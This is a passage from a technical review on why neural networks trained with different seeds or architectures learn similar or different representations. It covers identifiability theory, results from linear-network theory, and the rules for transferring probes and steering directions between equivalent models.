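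On new pairs from the same source, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, all 100 models got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that exposes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. This fails for "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The table shows the models' accuracy on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Random guessing would give 50%.

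| Construction in the sentence pair | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The models varied widely on four of the constructions but all failed on passives, so some of their behaviour was consistent even on unusual inputs.

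McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many local minima that the model is equally likely to reach, so small random differences in training determine where it ends up. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) later supports this. It reports that the models that did relatively well on these pairs and those that failed lie in separate basins of the loss.

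### Underspecified training

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which predictor it returns can then depend on the seed. This differs from the familiar problem of misleading data, where the best predictor for the training data relies on a shortcut, so every good run should learn that shortcut and fail in the same way.

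Their simplest example is a model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ that a person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. This rate is 0.2 per day both when $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ and when $\beta = 0.7$ and $D = 2$, so the two settings fit early data equally well. At the peak, however, about 30% of the population is infected in the first case and less than 5% in the second.

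D'Amour and colleagues found similar ambiguity in trained networks. They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points.

Two copies chose different labels for 25% of the ordinary pictures in 113 classes, and for 51% of the pictures in ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same classes in unusual positions and settings. Part of the increase comes from lower accuracy, because two networks that are usually wrong can choose different wrong labels. Retrained copies of a larger classifier, pretrained on 300 million images, chose different labels less often, for 9% of the ordinary pictures and 25% of the ObjectNet pictures. Those copies shared their pretrained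 weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, found that seeds generalised differently in a more abstract task. They fine-tuned vision models to decide whether two objects in a picture are identical, then tested them on other kinds of object. A vision transformer fine-tuned on squiggles usually transferred almost perfectly to handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs, but one of its five seeds did much worse. Two of the five seeds of a convolutional network fine-tuned on handwritten characters failed in the same way. Five seeds are too few to estimate how common these failures are, and Tartaglini and colleagues found this difference between seeds only in these two configurations.

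### How much of the variation is noise?

Some differences between seeds come only from the limited size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same recipe. Their test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points.

To find out whether the highest-scoring networks were really better, Jordan split the test set in half. The quarter of runs that did best on one half had almost no advantage on the other, where they beat the average by only 0.02 points.

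The errors on different pictures were also nearly independent across runs. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one picture correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If these events were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right, and 21.83% actually did. If all errors were independent, the test accuracy of the 60,000 networks would have a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)} \approx 0.145 \text{ points},$$

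where $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of networks that misclassify picture $i$ and $n$ is the number of pictures. The observed value was only slightly higher. From the excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited fresh data would have a standard deviation of just 0.033 points.

Small differences in test accuracy are therefore poor evidence that seeds generalise differently. But networks from different seeds can be equally accurate overall and still label the same picture differently, as they do with a picture that 36% of them classify correctly.

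Jordan's result also has limits. Among 1,000 ImageNet classifiers, the estimated standard deviation in accuracy on fresh data was 0.034 points for ordinary pictures but 0.257 points for sketches. In another test, the estimated standard deviation was 2.08 points among 1,000 fine-tuned copies of BERT-large and 0.21 points among copies of the smaller BERT-base.

Independent errors can't explain the results on HANS either. They would give the models' accuracies on $n$ test examples a standard deviation of at most $50/\sqrt{n}$ points. For swapped subjects and objects, the standard deviation between the 100 models was 17 points. Independent errors could produce that much variation only on a test of eight or fewer sentence pairs, and HANS has far more of each kind, so the models must differ systematically in how they treat such sentences.

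### Seeds in language-model pretraining

The 100 copies of BERT shared their pretraining, so they don't show how much that stage varies. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues repeated the pretraining of Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. With the original models, this gave ten seeds for each size. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was generally consistent across seeds, except in two runs of the largest model whose loss had spiked during training. The predictions of these two runs also had a much larger KL divergence from those of the other seeds, according to *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025).

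The models agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's $\kappa$, which is 1 if two models always choose the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. It peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. On a test with four equally popular answers, a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time.

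Van der Wal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the representations remain similar across seeds, because probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, performed about equally well on every seed. This shows that the models encode similar information, but it doesn't test whether one linear map relates their representations. They also measured angles between probes, but only for successive checkpoints of the same run.

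Some differences between seeds are differences in timing. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied when abilities appear in the same Pythia models. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the small models never learned it. At both 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training.

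The ability appeared abruptly, when several attention heads learned the patterns needed for copying. To test this, Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the first checkpoint that could do the task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. This recovered most of the missing performance. Two seeds may therefore differ at a given point in training because one has not yet learned these patterns. But the main experiments used only one prompt per task, so they don't show how broadly the seeds converge.

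Other differences persist after long training. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. To turn "The bird that can fly has eaten" into a question, English speakers move the main auxiliary verb and ask "Has the bird that can fly eaten?" A simpler rule moves the first auxiliary and gives "Can the bird that fly has eaten?" All the questions in the training data fitted both rules, although other sentences gave indirect evidence for one or the other.

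The three-layer models scored around 70% on sentences where the two rules give different answers, so they didn't apply either rule consistently. The six-layer models were more systematic, but they didn't all learn the same rule. Most of the 80 seeds scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the simpler rule.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a pretrained language model with half a billion parameters. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some of the 80 seeds scored near 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, while others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The training loss showed no such split. A model three times as large consistently scored about 25%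 or higher.

Pretraining a large model repeatedly is expensive, and the Pythia runs only go up to 410 million parameters. Those runs are therefore weak evidence about how much today's far larger models would vary between seeds.

### What a disagreement implies about the representations

In the exact theorem, an invertible matrix $A$ relates the embeddings of two softmax models, $f(x) = Af'(x)$, and a compensating map relates their unembeddings. If both relations held for every input, the models would always make the same predictions. So if two models make different predictions for a sentence, the relations can't both hold for that sentence.

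Two networks can disagree about an input even if their embeddings are the same, because their unembeddings may differ. But suppose their predictions agree on all training inputs, and the diversity condition holds there. The theorem then fixes $A$ and matches the unembeddings. If the networks disagree about a new input $x$, then $f(x)$ can't equal $Af'(x)$. No other matrix can relate the embeddings of both the training inputs and $x$, because the training embeddings span the space and so determine $A$ uniquely.

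The theorem allows such a disagreement, because its conclusion covers only the inputs on which the predictions agree. The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. The expected training loss doesn't depend on what a network does outside the training distribution's support, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited data could return networks that behave differently there.

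A simplified version of the HANS problem shows this. Suppose that in the training data, the first sentence implies the second exactly when it contains all of the second's words. One model's embedding is 1 if the first sentence implies the second and −1 if it doesn't. The other's is 1 if the first sentence contains all of the second's words and −1 if it doesn't. In both models, the log-odds of "implies" are three times the embedding.

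| Words overlap | Implication holds | Occurs in training | Embeddings | Probability of "implies" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 and 1 | 0.95 and 0.95 |
| No | No | Yes | −1 and −1 | 0.05 and 0.05 |
| Yes | No | No | −1 and 1 | 0.05 and 0.95 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 and −1 | 0.95 and 0.05 |

On the training data, the models make identical predictions and satisfy the theorem with $A = 1$. On the other two kinds of input, they give opposite answers, and relating their embeddings would require $A = -1$. The CCA between the models is 0 on an equal mixture of all four kinds but 1 on the training data, so a researcher who compared their representations only on ordinary data would find a perfect match.

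Almost any sentence could occur somewhere in a large collection of text, so most unusual prompts are probably very rare rather than outside the support. Rare inputs leave almost as much room for models to disagree, because near-optimal models can differ on them with little change in the loss. In the example, the KL divergence between the models is about 2.7 on inputs where they disagree. If such inputs made up one in 100,000 of the training data, the average divergence would be only 0.000027.

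### Three labels for 768 dimensions

The classifiers in the BERT experiment fail the diversity condition, so the experiment doesn't directly test the exact theorem. Ding and colleagues note that BERT-base has 768 neurons in each hidden layer, but MNLI has only three labels. Even identical predictions for every possible sentence would therefore fix at most two of the 768 dimensions. The same-different task has two labels, so its predictions can fix only one dimension.

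We can still learn from the HANS results about the few embedding dimensions that affect the predictions. Under the general version of Marconato and colleagues' theorem, these dimensions would match if the predictions did. Since the predictions differ on HANS, the models must also differ either in these dimensions or in their unembeddings.

Ding and colleagues computed similarity scores for the models on ordinary sentences, and these scores correlated to some extent with the models' accuracy on unusual sentences. The models therefore had not fully converged even on ordinary sentences.

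The Pythia models are a better test case, since they have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,024 dimensions. But they often give different answers to multiple-choice questions, so they don't meet the theorem's requirement of identical predictions.

### Which explanation survives

Because different seeds can generalise differently, training with the same recipe doesn't always produce the same representation, up to a linear map, for all possible inputs. Equal test accuracy doesn't imply equivalent representations either, since networks with the same accuracy can disagree about individual pictures. Similarly, a model that has learned the correct grammatical rule can have the same training loss as one that has learned the wrong rule.

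The theory still implies that on inputs where two models' log-odds agree closely enough for every label, and the diversity condition holds with some margin, their embeddings must be close to linearly related. Failures on HANS or on sketches don't contradict this, because the models' predictions don't agree there. The result can explain similar representations on ordinary inputs, but only for models whose predictions are that close, and equal accuracy doesn't show that they are.

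The objection also doesn't show that most of a representation varies between seeds. A difference along a single direction can reverse a model's answers to a whole class of sentences but barely change a similarity score that combines hundreds of directions. Two networks can therefore have very similar representations and still behave differently on the unusual inputs that matter most in a safety audit.

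## Would something other than identifiability explain the similarity better?

Identifiability theory describes the networks that make the best possible predictions, but not how training reaches one of them. Rival explanations attribute the similarity to the training process, patterns in the data, or demands that different networks share.

### One function from different starting weights

The clearest evidence that training matters comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied networks without nonlinearities. One weight matrix turns the input into a hidden representation, and a second turns that into the output:

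$$h = W_1 x, \qquad \hat{y} = W_2 h.$$

Each input stands for an item, such as a canary, and the output lists the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. As before, we can replace $W_1$ with $QW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2Q^{-1}$ for any invertible matrix $Q$ without changing the output.

For example, suppose a canary can move and fly, and a salmon can move and swim. Each item has its own input unit. The table shows three networks that all give the correct properties.

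| Hidden vector for the canary | Hidden vector for the salmon | Cosine similarity | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.16, 0.16) | (0.16, 1.16) | 0.27 | 5.5 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 6.0 |
| (1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.8 | 17.6 |

The function therefore doesn't determine whether the hidden layer represents the two animals as similar, unrelated or nearly opposite.

The first network has the smallest possible sum of squared weights for this task. Saxe and colleagues prove that all networks with the smallest sum have the same *similarity matrix*, which contains the inner product of the hidden vectors for each pair of items. The hidden layers of these networks can therefore differ only by a rotation or reflection.

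Training from small weights ends close to this solution. With a very small learning rate, training approximates a continuous process called *gradient flow*, which never changes the matrix $W_2^\top W_2 - W_1 W_1^\top$. If all the weights start near zero, this matrix starts near zero and stays there. For the second network in the table, all four entries of the matrix are 1, so gradient flow from tiny weights can't end at that network. Large starting weights can give the matrix large entries, which remain throughout training.

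Saxe and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. Two networks that started with small weights ended with nearly identical similarity matrices, although their individual neurons responded differently. When the starting weights were large, the two networks ended with different similarity matrices, even though they had learned the same function from inputs to outputs.

### Reshaping a network without changing its answers

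*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) later described every optimal solution of these two-layer networks. Most of these solutions allow almost any hidden representation. To show this, the researchers chose a solution in which the items' hidden vectors form the shape of an elephant.

Braun and colleagues did something similar with a nonlinear network that had 1,024 hidden neurons and recognised handwritten digits. They changed its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training pictures formed an image of two elephants. This preserved the predicted digit for every training picture, but not the network's exact outputs. They also found changes that preserved the outputs exactly and still removed the digit classes from the network's similarity matrix.

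They then asked what might favour representations that reflect the task. In the linear networks, neither accuracy on new data nor robustness to noise in the inputs does so. Robustness to noise in the weights does. If $X$ contains the training inputs, the expected loss under such noise is lowest for the optimal solutions that minimise

$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2 ,$$

and all of these have the same similarity matrix. In the nonlinear networks, adding redundant neurons or rescaling existing ones made accuracy fall faster under weight noise.

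Similar representations don't imply a shared function either. Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which kinds of solution they compared, and much less on whether the two networks computed the same function.

### The implicit regularisation of SGD

Most networks train by some form of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which updates the weights using a small random batch of examples at a time. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, argue that the randomness of these updates makes representations converge. To a first approximation, SGD with learning rate $\eta$ minimises

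$$\mathbb{E}[\ell]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and $\nabla\ell$ is its gradient with respect to the weights. Among solutions with the same loss, SGD therefore drifts towards those with small gradients.

Ziyin and Chuang study deep linear networks placed between fixed, invertible linear maps, which stand in for the rest of a larger network. They assume random noise in the training targets. Under these conditions, two networks of different depths and widths end with the same similarity matrix, up to a scale factor. This holds even if one network's inputs are an invertible linear transformation of the other's. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), where the theorem first appeared, adds that the result doesn't depend on the starting weights.

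This seems to contradict Saxe and colleagues, whose networks kept the effects of large starting weights, but those networks were trained by gradient flow, which has no random updates. Even with SGD, the gradient term vanishes once a network fits every example exactly, as it can in the canary task. The theorem requires noisy targets, which keep the gradients of individual examples from vanishing.

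For a two-layer network with equal noise in every output, the gradient term is a weighted sum of $\|W_1X\|_F^2$ and $\|W_2\|_F^2$. It therefore favours the same similarity matrix, up to scale, as robustness to weight noise does.

Weight decay, a common technique for keeping weights small, has a different effect because it penalises $\|W_1\|_F^2$ instead of $\|W_1X\|_F^2$. Suppose two networks have to reproduce the same pair of numbers, but the second network receives the first number multiplied by 100. With weight decay, that number is ten times larger in the second network's hidden layer than in the first's. Ziyin and Chuang conclude that weight decay can prevent perfect alignment between networks with different inputs.

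They also show that applying different transformations to the two networks' targets prevents perfect alignment. The theorem therefore can't explain the similarity between a vision model and a language model, which have different targets as well as different inputs. It also predicts too much similarity, because it implies that every layer matches every other layer, even within one network. But layers at different depths differ, which is why Kornblith and colleagues could identify the corresponding layer in a retrained network.

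### Training dynamics that large networks share

van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, look for behaviour that doesn't depend on the architecture. They treat the part of a network before a hidden layer and the part after it as arbitrary smooth functions, and follow the hidden representations of two inputs during training. With small starting weights, the final distance $d$ between these representations satisfies

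$$d^2 = c\,\|x_1-x_2\|\,\|y_1-y_2\|,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the inputs and $y_1$ and $y_2$ their targets. The architecture affects only the constant $c$. If $c$ is the same for every pair of inputs, all sufficiently flexible networks should therefore agree on the relative distances. For the canary and the salmon, both distances on the right are $\sqrt{2}$. With $c = 1$ this gives $d^2 = 2$, as in the network with the smallest weights.

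A smooth function must give similar outputs for nearby representations. If two inputs have different targets but their representations start close together, training has to move those representations apart. If the inputs have the same target, moving their representations together helps the network learn both. With large starting weights, the representations are already far apart, so the network can learn each output separately and leave the representations mostly as they started.

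After fitting two constants per network, van Rossem and Saxe matched the training curves of several architectures on a dataset of two points. On the XOR task, a 20-layer network merged inputs with the same answer, as predicted, but a two-layer network merged only one of the two pairs. For handwritten digits, the predicted and measured distances correlated at 0.70, or 0.51 without pairs from the same class.

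The measured distances for digits were averages over 50 training runs, so they don't show how closely individual networks agree. The theory also considers only two inputs at a time, and van Rossem and Saxe see no clear way to extend it to larger datasets.

### Patterns in the training data

Language models arrange the twelve months in a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this circle to the training text. Two months are strongly associated if they appear near each other much more often than chance would predict, and the strength of this association depends mainly on the interval between them. April and May, for example, are about as strongly associated as October and November.

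If we put these associations in a matrix, its eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves around the year. Simple word-embedding models learn the leading eigenvectors of such a matrix, so the embedding of month $m$ is, up to a rotation,

$$\big(a_1\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_1\sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\; a_2\cos\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\; a_2\sin\tfrac{4\pi m}{12},\;\dots\big).$$

The amplitudes $a_1, a_2, \dots$ decrease because the association between two months weakens smoothly as the interval between them grows. The first two coordinates therefore dominate, and they form a circle. But in modular addition, nothing in the task favours one frequency over another, so different networks learn different circles.

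The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal representations of a large language model. The months still formed a circle even when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are associated with a season, and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to recover the months' order. This robustness could explain why models trained on different texts learn the same structure.

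The proof covers only word embeddings. It doesn't describe how a language model uses context, for example to recognise that "May" is a month and not a verb.

### Attributes that every model encodes

In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) propose a broader account of what models share. They assume each input has a few attributes, such as being an animal or being outdoors. A model has a direction for every attribute and represents an input as a weighted sum of the directions for its attributes, plus noise.

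All the models have the same attributes but different directions, weights and noise. Two inputs that share many attributes should therefore be close together in any model with little noise and little overlap between directions. The exact distances can still differ because the weights differ. This would explain why models share neighbours more clearly than they share overall geometry.

Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a range of vision and language models. The sparse features were often more alike across the two modalities than the original activations. Subtracting each model's average representation and rescaling the result to unit length also consistently increased alignment.

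Their most distinctive finding is that language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common English words than on rare ones. The drop in alignment was roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{f}$, where $f$ is the word's frequency. Errors from limited samples usually scale the same way. Identifiability theorems that assume unlimited data don't predict this effect.

The account takes the linear encoding of attributes as given, so it doesn't explain why training produces that encoding. Bangachev and colleagues also suggest that wider models have higher CKA scores because their attribute directions overlap less, and the autoencoders they trained on 30 models showed less overlap at larger widths. The effect may be real, but one would still have to shuffle the inputs to find out how much of the increase in CKA is due to chance.

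### Overlapping constraints

Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* that two systems' representations should be similar to the extent that the systems' constraints overlap. They reject the idea that capable systems approach one best representation of the world. *Umwelt* is a biological term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. Bees, for example, see ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans can't. The corresponding constraints on an artificial network include its architecture, training data and objective.

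Under this hypothesis, differences between systems are also evidence. If all systems approach a single optimum, their remaining differences should be idiosyncratic errors. Bosch and colleagues point instead to systematic differences. For instance, many image classifiers rely on texture, while humans rely more on shape.

Their article reviews existing evidence and offers no mathematical model. Without an independent way to measure how much two sets of constraints overlap, the hypothesis could fit almost any degree of similarity. It also doesn't explain why runs with different random seeds differ, since they share the same architecture, data and objective.

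### Comparing the predictions

The table shows what each account implies when one part of training changes.

| Account | Optimiser | Starting weights | Width | Data | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit regularisation of SGD | Decisive | No lasting effect | No effect above a minimum | No effect from invertible linear changes to inputs | Transformed targets change the representation |
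| Shared training dynamics | Assumes gradient descent | Decisive | Small networks may deviate | Distances between inputs matter | Distances between targets matter |
| Data statistics | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Narrow embeddings keep only the strongest patterns | Decisive | Little effect if the model still learns co-occurrences |
| Linear attributes | Can change directions and weights | No specific prediction | Wider models have less overlap between directions | More data reduces noise | Changes the weights of attributes |
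| Overlapping constraints | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | Similar architectures agree more | Similar data increase agreement | Similar objectives increase agreement |

The choice of optimiser matters, since the attention heads that Bali and colleagues compared were more alike between seeds with AdamW than with Adam. AdamW applies weight decay differently, but the result need not contradict Ziyin and Chuang's claim that weight decay prevents alignment, because their argument concerns networks with different inputs. For networks trained on the same data, like those Bali and colleagues compared, the linear theory predicts that small weights make networks more alike.

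The evidence on starting weights is the most direct, because both Saxe et al. and van Rossem and Saxe deliberately varied the size of these weights, though only in small networks.

The evidence on width is mixed. Nielsen and colleagues found greater similarity between wider networks, which fits the idea that flexible networks share their dynamics. But Mahner and colleagues found no reliable relation between a vision model's size and its universality.

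The effects of changing the data and the objective fit the hypothesis of overlapping constraints. Kornblith and colleagues found that later layers differed between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on CIFAR-100. Mahner and colleagues found that the training task affected universality even when they compared networks on the same images, so the statistics of the images alone can't account for the task's effect.

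None of the accounts predicts how differently the 100 copies of BERT treated unusual sentences. The linear theory at least allows for such differences, because minimising $\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$ does not constrain how the first layer responds to input directions absent from training. Two networks can therefore have the same similarity matrix for the training inputs and still respond differently to a new kind of input.

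### How identifiability and training fit together

Some of these accounts complement identifiability theory. The theory describes the set of optimal representations, and training determines which one a network reaches. In the two-layer linear network, the function determines, up to an invertible linear map, the part of the hidden layer that affects the output. Training from small weights then narrows the possible maps to rotations and reflections.

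A similar step could bring the softmax theorem's matrix $A$ close to a rotation and so fill the gap between the theorem and neighbour overlap. In the earlier example with four inputs and three labels, the squared coordinates of the embeddings and unembeddings sum to 16 in the original model and about 1,100 in the stretched one. The same algebra as in the linear network shows that, among models with the same predictions, those with the smallest sum have embeddings that match up to a rotation or reflection.

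If training tends to keep embeddings and unembeddings small, that could therefore explain why networks with similar predictions have similar neighbours. Whether this tendency is strong enough is an empirical question, because weight decay acts on a network's weights and only indirectly on its embeddings.

The account based on data statistics also resembles an identifiability result. In the word-embedding models, the co-occurrence statistics determine the inner products between embeddings, which in turn determine the embeddings up to a rotation. Karkada and colleagues also explain why the representation has the shape it does.

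### Can identifiability theory include the rivals?

Reizinger and colleagues propose extending identifiability theory to cover starting weights, the course of training, finite data, and the inductive biases of architectures and optimisers. They model the proposal on singular learning theory, which extended classical learning theory to handle features of neural networks that the older theory couldn't.

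The linear results suggest that such an extension is possible. If the loss includes weight decay, its minimisers in the limit of weak decay are the networks with the smallest weights. Their agreement up to a rotation then counts as statistical identifiability as Nelson and colleagues define it.

Starting weights are harder to include, because they aren't part of the loss. The definition would have to compare the networks that a training procedure reaches, instead of all those that minimise the loss. Proving theorems under that definition would require analysing training dynamics. Simon and colleagues also look for an explanation in training dynamics, since they count shared representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of training should explain.

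The extended theory would then include the mechanisms its rivals propose. It could explain more of the observed similarity, but the claim that identifiability explains universality would no longer distinguish the theory from them.

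## What does a linear equivalence guarantee for a transferred probe or steering direction?

A probe uses a direction in representation space to read a concept, while steering adds a direction to the representation to change the model's behaviour. If two models are linearly equivalent, every direction in one has an exact counterpart in the other, but the rule for finding it is different for probes and steering directions.

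Suppose we find a direction in a *source* model with embeddings $f$ and want to use it in a *target* model with embeddings $f'$. We assume that the conclusion of the softmax theorem holds exactly, meaning $f(x) = Af'(x)$ and $g_0(y) = A^{-\top}g_0'(y)$ for every input $x$ and label $y$.

### One rule for probes and another for steering

A probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ gives an input the score $w^\top f(x) + b$. Substituting $Af'(x)$ for $f(x)$ gives

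$$w^\top f(x) + b = (A^\top w)^\top f'(x) + b.$$

The target model's probe is therefore $w' = A^\top w$, with the same constant. It gives every input the same score as the original probe.

Adding a steering direction $v$ to the source embedding changes the log-odds of label $y$ by $g_0(y)^\top v$. The relation between the unembeddings gives

$$g_0(y)^\top v = g_0'(y)^\top A^{-1}v,$$

so adding $v' = A^{-1}v$ to the target embedding has the same effect on every label. Under the diversity condition, no other vector does. If we add the corresponding vector at every step while the models write a text, both models choose each token with the same probabilities.

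The two rules agree for every direction only if $A^\top = A^{-1}$, which means $A$ is a rotation or reflection. If $A$ also rescales everything by a factor $s$, the two results point the same way but differ in length by a factor of $s^2$.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) warn that researchers often confuse probes with steering directions because software stores both as lists of $d$ numbers. For example, some studies steer with a probe's weights or measure the cosine similarity between a probe and a steering direction. These practices assume a particular geometry, which the model's predictions don't determine.

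### A worked example

Let the source be the earlier model with three labels and four inputs, whose unembeddings are $(1,0)$ for label a, $(0,1)$ for b and $(0,0)$ for c. Let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -3 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The target's unembeddings are then $(2,1)$, $(3,2)$ and $(0,0)$. The probe rule turns the source direction $(1,0)$ into $(2,1)$, while the steering rule turns it into $(2,-3)$, which is almost perpendicular to $(2,1)$.

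| Input | Source embedding | Target embedding | Source score with (1, 0) | Target score with (2, 1) | Target score with (2, −3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Q | (1, −1) | (3, −5) | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| R | (2, 1) | (3, −4) | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| S | (2, −1) | (5, −8) | 2 | 2 | 34 |

In the source, a threshold of 1.5 separates R and S from P and Q. The same threshold works in the target with $(2,1)$. No threshold works with $(2,-3)$, because Q scores higher than R but lower than S.

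For steering, adding $(1,0)$ in the source raises the log-odds of a against c by 1 and leaves b against c unchanged.

| Vector added in the target | Change for a against c | Change for b against c |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −3), from the steering rule | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1), from the probe rule | 5 | 8 |
| (1, 0), copied unchanged | 2 | 3 |

Only the steering rule has the intended effect. For input P, it raises the probability of a from 0.42 to 0.67. The vector from the probe rule lowers that probability to 0.05, because b gains even more than a.

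### Which properties carry over

| Property | Carries over? |
|---|---|
| Whether a flat boundary separates two groups of inputs | Yes |
| Accuracy of a transferred probe | Yes |
| Effect of a last-layer steering direction on predictions | Yes |
| How far a steering direction moves a probe's score, $w^\top v$ | Yes |
| Cosine similarity between two probes or two steering directions | No |
| Length of a direction | No |
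| What a single neuron responds to | No |
| Sparsity, the share of a direction's entries that are zero | No |

In the example, the steering directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are at right angles in the source. Their counterparts in the target, $(2,-3)$ and $(-1,2)$, have a cosine similarity of −0.99, and neither has a zero coordinate. Their lengths are about 3.6 and 2.2 instead of 1, so setting the steering vectors to equal length in both models wouldn't give them equal strength.

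Some interventions need both rules. To remove a concept, researchers often project a representation so that its component along a direction $v$ becomes zero. The projection measures that component, as a probe does, and then subtracts it, as steering does. Yao and colleagues cite a well-known study of refusal in language models that used the same estimated vector for both adding and projecting out.

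In the source, projecting out $(1,0)$ makes the log-odds of a against c zero for every input. In the target, we get the same result if we take each representation's dot product with $(2,1)$ and subtract that multiple of $(2,-3)$. An orthogonal projection that removes $(2,-3)$ leaves log-odds of 0.62 for P and −0.62 for Q.

Cosine similarity can be arbitrary even within one network. An attention head gives each token a key and a query, and uses the inner products between keys and queries to decide which tokens to draw on. Multiplying all keys by an invertible matrix and all queries by its inverse transpose preserves these inner products but can change the cosine similarity between keys. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding tokens according to the cosine similarity of their keys. Yao and colleagues note that it could therefore discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function.

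### Directions estimated separately in each model

Some estimation methods follow the right rule even when $A$ is unknown. A common steering direction is the *mean difference*, the average representation of inputs with a concept minus the average for inputs without it. If researchers compute it from the same inputs in both models, the mean difference in the source is $A$ times the one in the target, as the steering rule requires.

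*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compares the mean difference $\Delta\mu$ with the *Fisher discriminant*, $\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$. The matrix $\Sigma_W$ describes how representations vary within a class, so the discriminant gives less weight to directions in which they vary a lot. A short calculation shows that the discriminant follows the probe rule.

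Researchers usually have too few examples to invert $\Sigma_W$, so they replace it with $\Sigma_W + \lambda I$, where $\lambda > 0$. The resulting direction generally follows neither rule unless $A$ is a rotation or reflection. Penalising a probe's squared weights during training causes the same problem. Probes trained in either way on equivalent models can therefore disagree about some inputs.

We can also transfer a sparse autoencoder from one model to the other by transforming its weights, and every feature keeps the same activation. But an autoencoder trained from scratch on the target model may learn different features, because training minimises the squared reconstruction error, which changes when the linear map stretches the representations.

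### Why hidden layers are different

Researchers usually steer at a middle layer, where the softmax theorem doesn't apply. Even if a linear map relates the two models' activations exactly at such a layer, only the probe rule is guaranteed to work.

For example, suppose both models have a hidden activation $z$ that lies between −1 and 1 for every input. The source's later layers compute $z + 1$, and the target's compute $\max(0, z+1)$. The models have identical activations and outputs on every input, so any probe transfers perfectly. But if we steer both from $z = 0$ to $z = -2$, the source outputs −1 and the target outputs 0. Steering can produce activations that no input produces, and agreement on inputs doesn't constrain how the later layers process those activations.

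This can't happen at the last layer under the diversity condition, because the rest of the model is an inner product with the unembeddings, and the theorem relates the two models' unembeddings exactly.

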